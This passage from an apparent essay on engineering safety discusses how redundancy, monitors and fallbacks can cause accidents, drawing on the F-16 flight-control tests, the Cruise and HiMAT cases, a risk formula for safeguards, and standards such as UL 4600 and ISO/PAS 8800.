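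This precaution caused the trouble on flight 44. The pilot was pressing the rudder pedals fully at 170 knots, the speed below which the software was designed to ignore them. The computers had read their sensors at slightly different moments, and their airspeed readings differed by about 3 knots, so they passed on different amounts of the pilot's command. Their outputs drifted apart until each computer marked the other two as failed, although no hardware had failed. The backup did not take over, because its designers had not anticipated two simultaneous failures. The pilot landed safely using one computer.

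A protective device caused another problem. When a pilot switched on the emergency power unit at high engine speed, the voltage rose to 36 volts. Relays protected the flight computers from anything above 35 volts, so they disconnected the computers from the main supply and left them on batteries. With nothing connected, the voltage rose to 40 volts, which kept the relays open. Mackall found that every component had worked within its specification. Earlier ground tests had used lower engine speeds.

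Leveson's statement that the control software itself worked perfectly needs a qualification. The only software error in flight was indeed in the redundancy. The engineers had made the computers vote on a setting, but each computer then used its own value instead of the result. However, Mackall counts only departures from the specification as software errors, which excludes mistakes in the design itself. On flight 36 the aircraft went out of control for about three seconds and overloaded its tail because the engineers had designed the control rules with an oversimplified model of the airflow.

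In 175 hours of flight, the only hardware failure was an electrical connector, so the redundancy had many opportunities to cause trouble but few failures to protect against. A single computer would not necessarily have been safer, because Mackall estimates that each computer would fail about once in 6,200 hours, which is far too often if the aircraft depends on it. He recommends keeping the redundancy but giving all the computers the same sensor values.

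His figures also support testing the whole system after updates. In one year, the engineers made 129 software changes across 13 releases. Three errors turned up after a release had been approved for flight, and all three came from changes. Ground checks before flight caught two. Extensive tests, including simulations with the real hardware, had missed the third, the voting error, which appeared only in flight.

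### False alarms and unsafe fallbacks

Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the warehouse monitor flags 95 percent of unfamiliar pictures and 2 percent of familiar ones. In a million pictures it raises 950 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones, so only about one alarm in 22 is real. An operator who checks every alarm will soon have good reason to stop checking. Designers may also weaken the safeguard, as Uber did by adding the one-second pause before emergency braking. Requiring several flagged pictures in a row would remove many false alarms if the errors were independent, but it would also delay real alarms.

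An alarm can also point to the wrong part. Rushby describes an imaginary crash in which a fan blade breaks in an aircraft's left engine and the vibration overwhelms that engine's sensor. The vibration travels along the wing to the right engine, where a working sensor triggers the warning light for that engine, so the pilot shuts down the good engine.

Fallbacks have a similar weakness, because no single action is safe everywhere. Stopping protects a worker in front of the robot, but a robot that stops in an escape route can trap people in a fire. The Cruise taxi's pull-over would have been reasonable after a light knock from another car. In Rushby's account of HiMAT, another experimental aircraft, the software detected a failure in a redundant radio link and continued operating, but then would not lower the landing skids. The aircraft landed without them and suffered only minor damage.

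Designers can give a system several fallbacks and have it choose one to suit the situation. But if the choice depends on the component that has just gone wrong, the system may choose the wrong fallback. The Cruise taxi chose to pull over using the same faulty tracking that had made it brake late. A rule to stay stopped after hitting what might be a person would not have depended on which side of the car the software identified as hit.

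### When a safeguard reduces risk

Whether a safeguard helps on balance depends on the accidents it prevents, the accidents it causes, and how people change their behaviour because they rely on it. Let *a* be the number of accidents per hour without the safeguard and *c* the share of them it would prevent. It also acts *f* times an hour for no reason, and each time there is a probability *q* of an equally serious accident. If people respond by taking more risk, such as running the robots faster, let *k* be the factor by which dangerous situations increase. The safeguard reduces risk if

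k·a·(1 − c) + f·q < a

Suppose that without the scanner the robots would have one collision every 10,000 hours, and that the scanner prevents 90 percent of these but stops a robot needlessly once every ten hours. If nobody takes more risk because of the scanner, it is worthwhile as long as fewer than about one needless stop in 1,100 causes an equally serious accident, such as a forklift running into the robot from behind. If managers raise the speed until dangerous situations are ten times as common, the scanner brings no benefit, even if its needless stops are harmless.

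A monitor's detection rate therefore isn't enough evidence. The makers could first run the monitor without letting it act and record what it would have done, which would show how often it raises false alarms in ordinary work. They could then switch it on in half of their warehouses, chosen at random, and count how often a person comes within a robot's stopping distance. This happens much more often than a collision, so a difference would show up sooner. The makers should also record injuries and blocked routes near stopped robots, which that count would miss.

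### Standards and guidance

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a standard for autonomous products, is based on a safety case for the whole system. According to the National Academies committee, the developer has to support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning, including claims about design decisions and tests. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

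The committee's chapter on system engineering focuses more on the components. Six of its eight findings are about the components' errors, data or tests. The other two are that the system must hedge against uncertain outputs, and that it needs a process for noticing new kinds of objects and extending itself to handle them. The committee also recommends that a separate team collect its own test data, which could reveal assumptions shared by everyone who built the system.

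*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, by the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), deals with interactions more directly. It sets objectives at three levels: the computation that turns an input into an output, the architecture around it, and the complete platform, such as a car. One architecture objective is that the system tolerates inputs unlike those in training. The platform objectives include separate groups for interacting items, people and the environment. The club says the objectives are not yet "proven through use", although several projects have applied them.

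A company could satisfy much of this guidance and still leave the gap that Mackall found in the F-16's specifications, which set reliability requirements for component failures but none for false detections of failure. For an ML system, a corresponding requirement would limit how often each safeguard may act needlessly and state what the rest of the system must do when a safeguard does so. It would also have to cover many units acting at once. The highest level in the Safety Critical Systems Club's guidance is typically a single vehicle, so an analyst might check that one robotaxi waits safely at a traffic light that is out, but not check what happens when hundreds of robotaxis wait at the same time.
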